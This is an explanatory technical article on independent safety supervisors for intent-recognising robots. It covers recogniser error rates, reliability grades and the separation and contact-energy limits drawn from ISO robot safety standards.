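# Independent safety supervisors for robots that act on recognised human intent

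## What is a safety supervisor in a robot that acts on human intent?

A safety supervisor is a component of a robot that can block or change motion that would break a physical safety limit, such as a minimum distance to a person or a maximum contact force. It works separately from the software that interprets human intent, and it applies the same limits whether or not the robot has understood a gesture correctly.

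Traditional industrial robots repeat fixed programs inside cages or safety enclosures, which provide most of the protection. Some newer robots respond to human behaviour instead. When a person points at a cup, holds out an open hand or says a sentence, the robot infers what the person wants, chooses an action and reaches towards them. These robots need a safety supervisor because they sometimes infer the wrong intent, and handing things to people brings them close enough to hurt someone.

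### From a gesture to a motor command

A robot that acts on human intent works in stages. Cameras, microphones and force sensors supply raw data. An intent recogniser infers from this data what a person wants or is about to do, and outputs a label such as "wants the can". The robot then selects a matching skill, which is a self-contained behaviour such as picking up a can or waving. The skill generates the planned motion, which is the movement that the robot's planner or learned policy proposes to carry out next, often as target positions for every joint over the next fraction of a second. Motor controllers drive the joints to those targets.

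An error in the recogniser passes down this chain. If the recogniser mistakes a wave for the start of a handshake, the robot will push its hand towards somebody who is not expecting it, even if skill selection, motion planning and motor control all work correctly.

The safety supervisor usually sits between the planned motion and the motors, because every command passes through that point, whichever skill produced it. It needs the positions of the robot's joints and, in most designs, of people, but it does not need the intent label. It can hold back, slow or alter a movement, but it never starts a task.

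*RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) specifies this authority for a Unitree G1 humanoid that fetches supplies for a surgeon in a simulated operating theatre. One software layer slows the robot as it walks towards the surgeon's working area. Another monitors handovers through a vision-language model, a learned model that interprets images and text together, and can interrupt them. An independent runtime supervisor has priority over both. It monitors signals from the robot's body, and if it detects abnormal force, excessive joint speed or persistent joint oscillation, it ends the current skill and blocks all further motion commands until an external signal releases the robot. Engineers call this a latched stop, and a new estimate of what the surgeon wants cannot lift it.

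A safety rule inside the software that interprets intent differs from a safety supervisor. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for humanoids directed by large language models, puts its rules for slowing and stopping near a person in the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives once at the start. The model that coordinates work with the operator must therefore also keep the robot away from the operator, and one lapse can disrupt both tasks. The same set-up has a separate ultrasonic positioning system for the workspace boundary, which is much closer to a supervisor because it allows enforcement without the language model.

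### What the person wants and what the motion can do

The case for separation rests on a difference between two questions: "is this what the person wants?" and "can this motion hurt someone?"

Sensors cannot measure intent directly, so a recogniser has to guess it from posture, gaze, words and nearby objects. The same outstretched hand can mean "give me the plate", "stop" or nothing. People also gesture differently and sometimes change their minds halfway through a movement.

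Whether a robot's motion can injure someone depends on where the person's body is, how fast it could move, where the robot's arm is going, how heavy and fast the arm is, and how long it takes to brake. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) describes the functional view of safety taken by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which defines safety as a robot's capability to operate within limits on force, velocity, acceleration, energy transfer or space that keep risk to people acceptably low. The person's intent is not one of the limited quantities, and a robot forearm that strikes a hand at a given speed delivers the same energy whether or not the person asked for the movement.

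When a diner reaches across a table for the salt, the recogniser might misread the open hand as a request for a plate, and the robot would begin an unwanted handover. A supervisor with the correct position of the hand can still stop the arm in time, leaving the diner only somewhat annoyed. If the diner does want the plate but leans forward into the arm's path, the arm could hit their face even though the recogniser read their intent correctly.

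*Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) similarly divides human-robot collaboration into three levels. At the lowest level, the robot treats people as moving obstacles and avoids colliding with them. At the middle level it recognises the person's task, and at the top level it infers their intentions. Obstacle avoidance can run without either of the higher levels.

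The separation has limits. Recognising what someone is about to do helps predict where their hand will be, so a supervisor that ignores intent has to allow for more possible movements and will interrupt more often. Some skills, such as a handshake, also require contact, and a ban on all contact would make them impossible. Zanella and colleagues raise a more awkward case, in which a person suddenly runs into a robot that is standing still and behaving correctly. They also point out that a robot can satisfy the safety standards by staying switched off. A supervisor therefore has to work with limits that leave the robot able to do something useful.

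Industry has two established ways to set such limits when people and robots share a space. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot slow enough or far enough away that it stops before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the force, pressure or energy below pain and injury limits.

### RHINO, a humanoid with both components

In *RHINO*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system with an intent recogniser and a component they call a safety supervisor. Their robot, a Unitree H1 humanoid, faces a person across a table and moves only its head, arms and hands. It plays a waiter in one scenario and an office assistant in the other. It perceives mostly through a single stereo depth camera on its head.

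The recogniser is a Transformer, a type of neural network, that estimates the person's intention 30 times a second. Other programs first reduce the raw images to the posture of the upper body, the shape and position of each hand, the height of the head and the object nearest to each hand. The recogniser combines these with a record of what the robot is holding. The robot begins a skill only after the recogniser has detected the same intention for a set number of consecutive frames, which filters out momentary misreadings but not a gesture that it consistently misreads.

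The robot has 23 skills. Seventeen involve objects, such as picking up a can, taking a plate from the person's hand, stamping a document, or switching off a lamp when the person lies down on the desk for a nap. The other six are expressive motions such as waving, shaking hands and raising a can to say cheers. Chen and colleagues trained a separate policy for each object skill on 81 to 115 demonstrations, recorded while a human operator controlled the robot remotely. Many of these skills have a reverse, so if the person changes their mind while the robot is picking up a can, the robot can put it back. Skills also have starting conditions. For example, saying cheers requires a can in the robot's right hand. If the hand is empty, the planner inserts the skills needed to fill it, so one misread gesture can set off several movements in a row.

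Chen and colleagues scored the recogniser by mean average precision, which measures how well its confidence ranks true cases above false ones for each intention, averaged over all intentions. A perfect ranking scores 1.0. They validated the recogniser on a fifth of the original recordings. For the deployment test, three people performed every intention in front of the robot.

| Recogniser | Validation, dining | Validation, office | Deployment, dining | Deployment, office | Estimates per second |
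|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHINO | 0.982 | 1.0 | 0.787 | 0.643 | 30 |
| RHINO without hand details | 0.999 | 0.925 | 0.729 | 0.587 | 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | – | 0.573 | 0.564 | about 0.46 |

The most useful result here for safety is the fall from near-perfect scores to 0.787 and 0.643. It shows that a recogniser can do very well on recordings and be much less reliable with people in front of it. Mean average precision is not an error rate, so the lower score does not mean that the robot misreads 36% of gestures in the office, and three people are a small sample. The general-purpose model in the last row is now old, but newer models can also be slow. In the 2026 tests by Jia and colleagues, the vision-language monitor took 4.833 seconds on average to respond to a hazard, while the force-based response took about 20 milliseconds. The two responses had different triggers, so the comparison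 is rough.

Chen and colleagues also built some caution into RHINO's skills. They added demonstrations in which a person gets in the way, for example by taking the can as the robot reaches for it, to teach the robot to withdraw. When such cases made up 1% of the training data, the robot never responded properly in any of the three skills tested. At 20%, it responded properly in 85% of trials for picking up a can, 60% for stamping paper and 90% for stacking a plate. The final models had more data and did better. Still, a reaction that depends this heavily on the mix of training examples is a poor final safeguard, which is a practical reason to have a separate check.

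RHINO's supervisor is much simpler than its recogniser. It uses the joint angles to calculate the positions of points along the robot's arms. The paper gives fourteen points per arm, but the positions it lists add up to seven. The camera software supplies five points for each human hand. The supervisor checks the distances between hand and arm points thirty times a second, and halts the robot in its current pose if any distance falls to 0.1 metres or less. Movement resumes once the distance is safe again. This check does not use the recogniser's label. The threshold could hardly be much larger, because handshakes and plate handovers bring a human hand right up to the robot's.

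RHINO's supervisor falls short of the "global guarantee of safe robot actions" that Chen and colleagues call it. It tracks only hands, so a face or shoulder in the arm's path does not trigger a halt. It also reacts only to the current distance between hand and arm, not to where the arm is going next. It therefore stops an arm that is nine centimetres from a hand and moving away, but not one that is fifteen centimetres from a hand and moving quickly towards it. ISO 13855, the standard on the placement of protective equipment, uses a speed of up to 2 metres per second for a reaching hand. At that speed a hand covers almost 7 centimetres between two checks, and the robot then needs further time to stop. RHINO's supervisor is simpler than related designs that check a planned motion before the robot carries it out. The experiments evaluate the recogniser, the motion generator and the object skills,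 but not the supervisor, so how often it would stop the arm in time is unknown.

The paper lists several ways the system can fail. Estimates of 3D position from the camera drift over time, and they are lost when objects or the robot's own arms block the camera's view. Chen and colleagues write that these errors lead both to misunderstood intentions and to incorrect judgements by the supervisor, a weakness of any two components that share a sensor. Occlusion by the robot's arm is a particular problem because a hand just behind the arm is one the supervisor most needs to locate. The zero position of the arm joints can also shift slightly, so the supervisor works from a wrong position for the robot itself. Ageing electronics add to the imprecision. Unfamiliar clothing or an unexpected arrangement of objects can make a skill fail, and an unusual sitting posture or body shape can upset the estimates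 of both posture and intention. The paper's remedy for such mistakes is that the person can step in and correct the robot, which helps more when the robot picks the wrong can than when it hits the person's hand.

The runtime supervisor in RoboAssist does not depend on a camera, and Jia and colleagues tested it in situations that the visual layer could not see. The rate of successful protective responses rose from 40% without the supervisor to 100% with it, but in only five trials. A supervisor that relies on force signals can react only after contact has begun, so it can limit a collision but not prevent it.

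### Safe states, dangerous failures and reliability grades

When a supervisor steps in, it has to bring the robot to a safe state, meaning a condition that the designers accept as harmless and that the robot can hold. For most machines this is standstill with the power off. RHINO's safe state is an arm frozen in its current pose. A walking humanoid falls over when it loses power, so its safe state is a balanced stand, which Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* lasts only as long as the balancing software keeps working. They cut the safety signal to a Unitree G1 in twelve trials, and each time the robot came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. RHINO restarts by itself after a stop, but in their design a person must acknowledge the stop before the robot moves again, in line with the rule against automatic restart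 in the standards for stopping machines.

A supervisor can fail in two ways. It can stop the robot when nobody is nearby, which wastes time. It can also fail dangerously, leaving the protection unable to act when someone needs it, as when a camera freezes on an old image and the supervisor keeps reporting an empty workspace. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) defines dangerous failure more narrowly for a camera-based check, as the robot touching a person although the check had passed the motion as safe. A wrong prediction of where the person will be does not count by itself, because the arm may be somewhere else at the time.

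Engineers express the reliability of a safety function as its dangerous failures per hour, or PFH_D, the average hourly probability that the function fails in a way that can cause harm. (The German accident insurers' association, in DGUV's *Performance Level Calculator*, writes PFH and speaks of an average frequency, which for such small numbers comes to the same thing.) For the camera-based check the calculation is

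PFH_D = N_h × P(F) × P(D | F)

where N_h is the number of checks in an hour, P(F) is the probability that a prediction fails, and P(D | F) is the probability that a failed prediction ends in contact.

Machine safety standards sort these values into performance levels from a to e, with e the most reliable. Collaborative robots usually need performance level d (PL d) for their safety functions. The table in Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* gives the range for PL d as 10^-7 to just under 10^-6. For one robot in continuous operation, that means a dangerous failure about once in 114 to 1,140 years. A fleet of a thousand such robots would have between one and nine a year, though not every one would injure somebody. A supervisor that runs 30 times a second makes 108,000 checks an hour, so by the formula above, the chance that a given check fails and ends in contact has to stay below about one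 in a hundred billion. The humanoid papers report only a handful of trials, far too few to show that.

A low failure rate is also not enough to earn the grade. IFA (2017), the research institute of the German accident insurers, explains that the performance level also depends on component lifetime, how well self-tests find faults and whether the structure tolerates a fault. Most of the structures in the standard also need measures against common-cause failure, in which one fault disables two components meant to back each other up. Designers must also deal with faults present in the product from the start, such as software errors and wrong specifications. IFA warns that if they neglect these faults, even the best probability figures are of no benefit.

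How far the grade binds a robot depends on where it works. ISO revised its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the revision largely dropped the blanket requirement for PL d and now gives each safety function a default grade, from which a designer may depart after a fuller risk assessment. The default is PL d for speed limits and for protective stops, which a supervisor uses to halt a robot to protect someone. However, ISO (2025) limits the part of the standard that covers complete robot applications to industrial workplaces, excluding medical and healthcare uses, consumer products and service robots to which the public has access. The standard would therefore not require PL d for the supervisor of a RHINO waiter in a restaurant or a RoboAssist humanoid in a real operating theatre, but PL d would still serve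 as a benchmark.

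## What goes wrong when safety depends on reading people correctly?

If a robot has no safety supervisor and only a correct estimate of what people want keeps its arm away from them, an error in that estimate can put them in physical danger. Recognisers fail in several ways, some of which are easier to fix with better training than others. One danger would remain even if the recogniser were always right.

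### How a misreading becomes a movement

The simplest error is to mistake one gesture for another. A recogniser usually reduces a hand to a short list of numbers, such as joint positions, and easily confuses gestures whose numbers are close. Muhtadin, Darmawan and colleagues (2025), in *Hand Gesture Recognition for Collaborative Robots Using Lightweight Deep Learning*, let people steer a UR5 robot arm with eight hand gestures. Their recogniser confused a fist with a thumbs-up, which differs only in the thumb. A movement command keeps the arm moving until the gesture ends or changes, so a misread gesture can drive the arm the wrong way for as long as the person holds the pose.

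Ordinary movements can also look like commands, which researchers call the Midas touch problem. *A Dataset of Naturally Occurring, Whole-Body Background Activity to Reduce Gesture Conflicts* (2015) ran a proven gesture recogniser on recordings of everyday activity and found that it detected a very large number of commands that nobody had given.

*Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* reports an experiment in which a robot arm moved towards people because it misread their intent. The person lines up parts and the arm pushes them together. The arm normally steers away from the person's wrist, but moves towards it if the recogniser infers that the person wants to guide the arm by hand. In one case, a person reached past the gripper for a part, the recogniser classified this as a request for help, and the robot switched from avoiding the hand to approaching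 it. At least one such false detection occurred in 54 of 116 trials. One participant reported feeling unsafe because the robot was trying both to avoid collisions and to cooperate. The trials took place in a laboratory with the arm at 30% of its maximum speed, and they show how often the robot approached someone by mistake, not how often it would hurt them.

In the same experiment, a person thought that an assembly step had failed and reached for the robot, then saw that nothing was wrong and pulled back while the arm was still approaching. Recognisers are slow to follow such reversals because they infer intent from past movement, and many are designed to resist sudden changes. The one used here sets the chance that an intention stays the same from one thirtieth of a second to the next at 99%, which implies that the average intention lasts a little over three seconds. An improved version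 checks for mistaken requests, but it sends the robot back to its own work only after the evidence has indicated a mistake for more than a second.

Recognition can also be correct but late, because a recogniser needs data from enough of a movement to classify it. Belcamino, Le and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributed Multi-Modal Sensing Approach for Human Activity Recognition*, used a three-second moving window. Ten people touched a sensor on a moving UR5, and the robot changed course when it recognised the touch. The median time from the experimenter's instruction to the robot's response was 3.54 seconds, which includes the time people took to react and walk up to the arm. Even at a cautious 0.25 metres per second, an arm travels almost 90 centimetres in that time. For pushing, pulling and squeezing, which are what a person would do to an arm pressing on their wrist, the average was about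 ten seconds, because the recogniser often missed the first attempt.

Most recognisers choose from a fixed list of intentions, and a person may want something not on it. If somebody stumbles and grabs the robot's arm for support, the recogniser may still assign the closest intention on the list, even though none fits. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) describes a milder case with a coffee-making robot in public use. When the robot made errors, some people tried to help it. The robot could not recognise the help, and some of their attempts caused further errors.

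Recognisers have trouble with unfamiliar people and places because they learn incidental features of their training data along with the gesture. Salih, Chaabeni and Aït Oufroukh (2026), in *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control*, trained a classifier on the positions of hand joints in a camera image. The same gesture produces different positions when the person stands further back, because the hand looks smaller. Accuracy in a new session tended to be higher when its hand sizes matched those in training, although this was an exploratory comparison of only twelve pairings. RHINO's designers report similar trouble with unfamiliar clothing and body shapes.

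A robot can also read a person's intention correctly and still move unsafely, as when its arm hits a diner who did want the plate but leaned into its path. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three learned robot policies on 13 simulated tasks with people. When the person and robot had to handle something together, the robot often failed despite having the right intention, because it moved too early or too late. When a person interfered, the robot often continued with its original plan and came unsafely close to them. The best success rate was 0.533 when the person gave instructions, 0.500 when they worked together and 0.100 when the person interfered. *HABIT* (2026), which presents a training dataset for robots that work around people, reports that missed gestures were the most common failure when a person directed the robot. When the two worked side by side on separate tasks,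 the most common failures were collisions, which a better gesture recogniser would do little to prevent.

### Measured error rates

Three recent studies give error rates for recognising hand movements, touches and pushes on a robot arm. Two report F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases the recogniser finds. Macro-F1 averages F1 over all classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

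| Study | What the recogniser classifies | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belcamino and colleagues, offline | 14 kinds of touch, plus "idle" | Three-second clips from 8 people | Accuracy 94.64%, F1 95.60% |
| Belcamino and colleagues, online | The same | About two hours of continuous recordings from 4 people | 83.92% of frames correct |
| Muhtadin and colleagues | 8 hand gestures seen by a camera | A random quarter of the samples | Accuracy 93.5% |
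| Song, Liang and Zheng (2026), in *TATIC* | 5 meanings of a push on the arm | Held-out robot movements | Macro-F1 0.904 |
| Song and colleagues, new layouts | The same | 250 episodes in rearranged workspaces | Macro-F1 0.871 |

Belcamino and colleagues combined a glove containing eight motion sensors with a soft, touch-sensitive cylinder. Their system scored 94.64% in the offline test and 83.92% in the online test. A higher offline figure is an F1 score, so it can't be compared fairly with the online figure, which is not. Two of the four people in the online test had also supplied training data, which probably raised the online score.

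Belcamino and colleagues conclude that most online errors were delays, but their own breakdown does not support this. While nobody was touching the sensor, the recogniser reported a non-existent action 13.10% of the time and kept reporting a finished action 7.87% of the time. Reporting a non-existent action is the more worrying error for safety because it can start a movement that nobody asked for. They also come close to making the case for a separate supervisor. They suggest that the touch sensor could quickly detect the start of contact and trigger a safety response while the classifier works out what the touch means.

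Muhtadin and colleagues' 93.5% accuracy for hand gestures means about 26 errors in 400 validation samples, and they recommend using a separate test set. They report 92.3% success in user trials, but the trial they describe had four men doing two tasks each, with one failure in total, which is 87.5%. They also limited the range of the joints, capped the torque and cut the arm's speed to 20% of its maximum. These limits apply whatever gesture the system recognises, but they do not adjust for where the person is.

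Song and colleagues studied pushes of half a second to two seconds on a seven-joint robot arm. The robot estimates the force from its joint torques and assigns the push one of five meanings: guide, yield, slow, stop or switch to another target. The recogniser often confused "guide" with "yield", since people express both by pushing sideways. "Guide" bends the next stretch of the robot's path, whereas "yield" makes the planner keep a larger clearance around the work area. Someone who pushes the arm away to get more room may therefore get only a brief detour. The recogniser also missed about one "stop" push in nine. Even a recognised "stop" pauses the robot in software, which Song and colleagues distinguish from a hardware safety stop.

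Misrecognising a command does not always make the robot move wrongly. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenZilo*, asked ten members of their laboratory to control a wheeled, four-legged robot through a smart ring. The system misrecognised 19 of 250 gesture commands, and the robot made eight unintended movements. With speech, the system misrecognised 13 of 250 commands, and the robot made seven unintended movements. Some of the other errors produced no action, which is harmless when the command is "turn left" but not when it is "stop". The stop gesture stopped the robot in 46 of 50 trials, and the spoken command did so in 48 of 50.

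### Why offline accuracy overstates performance in use

Researchers usually measure offline accuracy by setting aside part of their recordings for testing. If they choose individual frames at random, the test set contains near-copies of training frames, because frames taken milliseconds apart look almost the same. Salih and colleagues measured this effect with one drone operator and seven gestures. In their reference session, recorded in daylight against a plain wall, a random split gave an accuracy of 0.997. The average fell to 0.910 when they tested each session on a classifier trained only on the others. With video from the drone's own camera, it was 0.783 on the ground and 0.850 in flight, with the drone locked in a hover. Flight itself does not explain the loss, since the classifier did better in the air than on the ground. Salih and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the stricter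 tests. All the recordings show the same operator, so even the lower figures probably overstate accuracy for other people.

A similar problem arises when the same people appear in both training and test data. The recogniser can then learn how those individuals move and still fail on someone new. *HARENA* (2026), a benchmark for recognising activities from sensors, cites an average loss of ten percentage points when researchers prevent this overlap. *Subject-Held-Out Evaluation of Deep Ground Reaction Force Estimators Across Two Laboratories* (2026) cites comparisons in which splitting the data by recording instead of by person inflated accuracy by 5 to 33 points. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) re-examined a published gesture recogniser for rescue drones and concluded that such overlap was the most plausible explanation for its reported results.

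Gestures are also far more frequent in offline tests than in ordinary life. "Idle" was one of fifteen equally common classes in the offline data of Belcamino and colleagues, but a person working beside a robot may go many minutes without signalling to it. *Online hand gesture recognition using Continual Graph Transformers* (2025) notes that most time windows in continuous use contain no gesture. Even a low false-positive rate can therefore produce more false commands than real ones in an hour with few gestures.

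The classes that a classifier confuses can also change between testing and use. In their ground test, Salih and colleagues found that the classifier tended to misclassify "right" as "back", and before the flights they predicted in writing that it would do so again. In flight, it classified "right" correctly in 98.5% of frames but "back" in only 33.6%, mostly labelling the rest "left" or "right". Correcting the confusion found on the ground would not have addressed the one that occurred in flight.

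### From recognition errors to dangerous events

To see how accurate a recogniser would have to be if it were the only protection, suppose it makes one decision a second and is right 99.9% of the time, which is better than any of the results from realistic tests above. It makes 3,600 decisions an hour, of which an average of 3.6 are wrong. As with the camera-based check, the hourly rate of dangerous events is the number of decisions per hour times the error rate times the share of errors that become dangerous.

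To keep the total below 10^-6 an hour, the upper limit for performance level d, the last factor has to be below 10^-6 ÷ 3.6, which means that fewer than about one error in 3.6 million can be allowed to lead to a dangerous event.

Such a robot would not necessarily hurt someone every hour, or even every year, because most errors are harmless. The person may be out of reach, the robot may be moving slowly, or the wrong label may not start a movement. Errors also come in runs, because a recogniser that misreads a held gesture will often misread it again a second later, so 3.6 wrong decisions may amount to a single incident. The 10^-6 limit applies to dangerous failures of a safety function, and the recogniser's errors count towards it only because nothing else protects the person in this example.

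In the example, the rate of dangerous events would depend heavily on the share of errors that become dangerous, which none of the recognition studies measured. If that share were one in a thousand, there would be a dangerous event about every 278 hours, and the recogniser would need an accuracy of about 99.99997% to meet the limit. Assuming that errors are independent, testers would need almost 11 million decisions in a row without an error to demonstrate this accuracy with 95% confidence, which would take 3,000 hours at one decision a second.

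A safety supervisor has to meet equally strict figures, but it works from quantities that sensors can measure.

### Could better recognition, thresholds or confirmation be enough?

Training improves recognisers, but a separate check may still be needed because robots that understand more commands also have more commands to confuse. When Liu and colleagues added simulated examples of people to the training of a small real arm, it succeeded in 13 of 30 trials instead of 3. But in offline tests by Ding, Wang and colleagues, the accuracy of their better gesture model fell from 95.0% with four gestures to 88.2% with twelve.

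Some of the difficulty also comes from the task itself. In *When to Act*, Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) tried to predict which of 21 kinds of action a person in a kitchen would do next, half a second before it began. Their model was right about 40% of the time, and a different type of network did no better. They attribute this to ambiguity, since people may start with the same movement whether they are about to cut or pour.

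Another reply is to let the robot act only when the recogniser is confident. This requires the stated confidence to match how often the recogniser is right, and neural networks tend to be overconfident. Gaus and colleagues corrected for this with a method called calibration, which reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 0.40 to 0.04 without changing the accuracy. Their assistive device then acts only if the confidence reaches a threshold τ. If the calibration error above the threshold is at most ε, then

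share of actions that are correct ≥ τ − ε

With a threshold of 0.9 and an error of 0.04, this guarantees that at least 86% of actions are correct, so up to 14% may be wrong. That is useful for deciding when to offer help, but it is very far from the rates in the example above. The rule also assumes that doing nothing is safe. This holds for this device, which goes back to following the person's own movement, but not for a robot halfway through handing over a hot pan.

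Thresholds may also fail to separate commands from everyday movement. In *On-Demand Myoelectric Control Using Wake Gestures to Eliminate False Activations*, Eddy, Campbell and colleagues (2024) recorded muscle signals from the forearms of 20 people as they typed, wrote, walked, used a phone and drove a simulator. Rejecting low-confidence readings was only slightly better than guessing at filtering out these activities, because the recogniser was often confident about movements that were not gestures. A stricter threshold can also make a robot reject the right person. The drone built by Salih and colleagues obeys gestures only while it recognises its operator's face. Raising the threshold for a match from 0.18 to 0.55 made it reject the rightful operator in 35.1% of frames, up from 7.3%.

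A confirmation gesture works better against accidental commands. Eddy and colleagues had people snap their fingers to switch gesture control on and off. The system ignored more than 99.9% of other movements, but it checked for a snap every 50 milliseconds, so a 99.9% rate would still allow 72 false activations an hour. The actual counts were close to zero, but each person contributed only about 20 minutes of everyday activity, and the analysis left out two outliers, one of whom had seven false activations. The system also missed 19% of snaps in one task and 25% in the other. Deliberate gestures did better in *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (2026), successfully triggering a prosthetic hand in 88% to 95% of cases, depending on the gesture, over 1,302 trials.

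Most participants in the finger-snap study did not mind repeating a missed snap, and preferred that to accidental activations. Accepting missed gestures to avoid accidental activations is sensible when the gesture starts something, but bad when it is meant to stop something, because a person whose hand is about to be trapped may not get a second try. Once the control is on, the recogniser can still confuse one command with another.

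The last reply, that recovering from errors matters more than avoiding them, is weaker when errors are hard to detect or cannot be undone. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) calculates that if a robot fails at 5% of tasks and then fails to recover in 5% of those cases, the overall failure rate is only 0.25%. This assumes that recovery is equally likely to fail after any kind of error, but a blocked camera that causes a misreading may also hide the evidence that something has gone wrong. The calculation also counts a recovered error as no failure, which suits errors that the robot can undo. The paper's own example is a robot that sorts radioactive waste in a sealed box, and one of the errors it lists is breaching the containment. A second attempt does not reverse a breach, or an injury such as a crushed finger.

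## Which physical limits does the supervisor enforce?

The two established ways of setting limits are speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. Both result in a maximum speed for the robot, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) points out. The supervisor can therefore calculate the highest speed currently permitted and slow or stop any planned motion that exceeds it.

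### Keeping enough distance to stop

The separation rule adds up everything that can close the gap between a person and a robot before the robot has stopped. Suppose that an arm moves towards someone at speed v_r. The sensors and the controller need a reaction time T_r before the brakes act. The arm then slows at a constant rate a, which takes v_r / a seconds. Four distances count:

- The person keeps walking towards the arm at speed v_h until the arm has stopped, and covers v_h × (T_r + v_r / a).
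- The arm continues at full speed during the reaction time, and covers v_r × T_r.
- The arm covers another v_r² / (2a) while it brakes.
- A margin C allows for errors in the measured positions, and for any part of the body that gets past the sensor before the sensor responds.

The current distance d between them must be at least the sum:

d ≥ v_h × (T_r + v_r / a) + v_r × T_r + v_r² / (2a) + C

Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, use this sum to set the size of a protective field, the zone around a robot in which a person's presence stops it. A supervisor that measures the distance continuously needs the reverse calculation, from distance to speed. The sum is a quadratic equation in v_r, and its positive solution is the highest permitted speed towards the person:

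v_max = √(v_h² + (a × T_r)² + 2a × (d − C)) − a × T_r − v_h

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) gives the same solution and applies it to a UR10e arm with a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², a human speed of 1.6 m/s and a margin of 0.25 metres. At a distance of 1 metre, the square root comes to 2.54 m/s. Subtracting 0.375 for a × T_r and 1.6 for the person leaves a permitted robot speed of 0.56 m/s. The person's assumed movement accounts for 60 centimetres of that metre, the margin for 25 and the robot's movement for only 15.

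The next table gives the results for other distances, and for a human speed of 2.0 m/s, which some papers use instead.

| Distance to the person | Highest robot speed if the person moves at 1.6 m/s | Highest robot speed if the person moves at 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.41 m/s | 1.22 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s | 0.85 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.56 m/s | 0.43 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.31 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.01 m/s | 0 |

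At half a metre, the robot may approach at only about 0.01 m/s. Below 0.49 metres it may not approach at all, because the person could cover 24 centimetres during the reaction time and the margin takes up the rest. Braking twice as hard would raise the permitted speed at half a metre only from 0.01 to 0.02 m/s, compared with a rise from 0.56 to 0.91 m/s at 1 metre. Shortening the reaction time to 0.05 seconds would help more at close range, allowing the robot to approach at 0.23 m/s from half a metre away.

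The limit applies only to the robot's velocity towards the person, so an arm moving away can continue. For an approaching arm, the values above require far more distance than the 0.1 metres at which RHINO's supervisor halts the robot.

Walking robots need much more room. Ding and colleagues note that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. Their Unitree G1 took up to 1.3 seconds to stop, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 2.1 metres. The humanoid may also be walking towards the person, which adds its speed to theirs. Ding and colleagues therefore restrict the robot's route and commanded speed, and they present the resulting distance as a worst-case estimate based on measurements, not as a certified separation.

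A larger protective field lets the robot move faster, but people also enter it more often, and each entry stops the robot. Bajrami and colleagues recorded where people stood in two working factory cells and used the recordings to propose better field sizes. In one cell they reduced the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, which would lower the permitted speed from 1.21 to 0.96 m/s with the values of the worked example. Productivity still rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. A tracking error could make a proposal worse without weakening the protection, because the recordings only helped to choose among fields that already satisfied the separation rule, and a safety engineer had to review each proposal.

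### Is the human speed 1.6 or 2.0 metres per second?

Bajrami and colleagues use a human speed of 1.6 m/s, citing ISO 13855. Ding and colleagues cite the same standard for 1.6 m/s when a person is walking and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. The current edition, from November 2024, contains both speeds.

Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment, explains that if a calculation with 2.0 m/s gives a separation of more than 0.5 metres, the designer may use 1.6 m/s instead, but must keep at least 0.5 metres. In the worked example, even a stationary robot needs 0.55 metres at 2.0 m/s, so the designer may use 1.6 m/s. This gives 0.49 metres, which must be rounded up to 0.5. The column for 1.6 m/s is therefore a fair reading of the standard for every distance in the table.

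The assumed approach speed matters more at closer range. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, assume that no part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s, and cite the 2010 edition of ISO 13855. They also report that earlier methods of the kind they build on can keep a robot moving when a person is only about 0.2 metres away. At that distance a hand is the part most likely to reach the robot, and the current edition prescribes 2.0 m/s for hands, so a proof that assumes 1.6 m/s does not cover a hand moving at the prescribed speed.

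People can move faster than either figure. ISO's standard *Safety of machinery* (2024) excludes running, jumping and falling, and applies to people aged 14 and over. For both reasons, it does not cover a small child running towards a robot waiter. Where a standard for a particular machine differs from this one, the machine's standard takes precedence, so the separation formula in ISO 10218 applies to industrial robots.

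### Making contact without causing injury

A robot that must stop half a metre away cannot hand anyone a plate. For contact, the supervisor has to limit how hard the robot can hit someone, and the simplest measure is the kinetic energy of the moving arm:

E = ½ × m × v²

Here m is the effective mass, which is how heavy the arm feels at the point of contact when pushed in the direction of the impact. It differs from the arm's total mass because the joints let some parts swing out of the way, and it changes with the arm's posture.

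Thumm and colleagues built a supervisor called SARA shield that slows the robot when contact is possible. In one test, their Schunk arm had an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms at the contact point. They use the energy limit of 0.49 joules that the final draft of the revised ISO 10218 sets for a blunt impact on the hand. The highest permitted speed is then √(2 × 0.49 / 4.26), or about 0.48 m/s. The limit for the face is 0.11 joules, which lowers the permitted speed to about 0.23 m/s.

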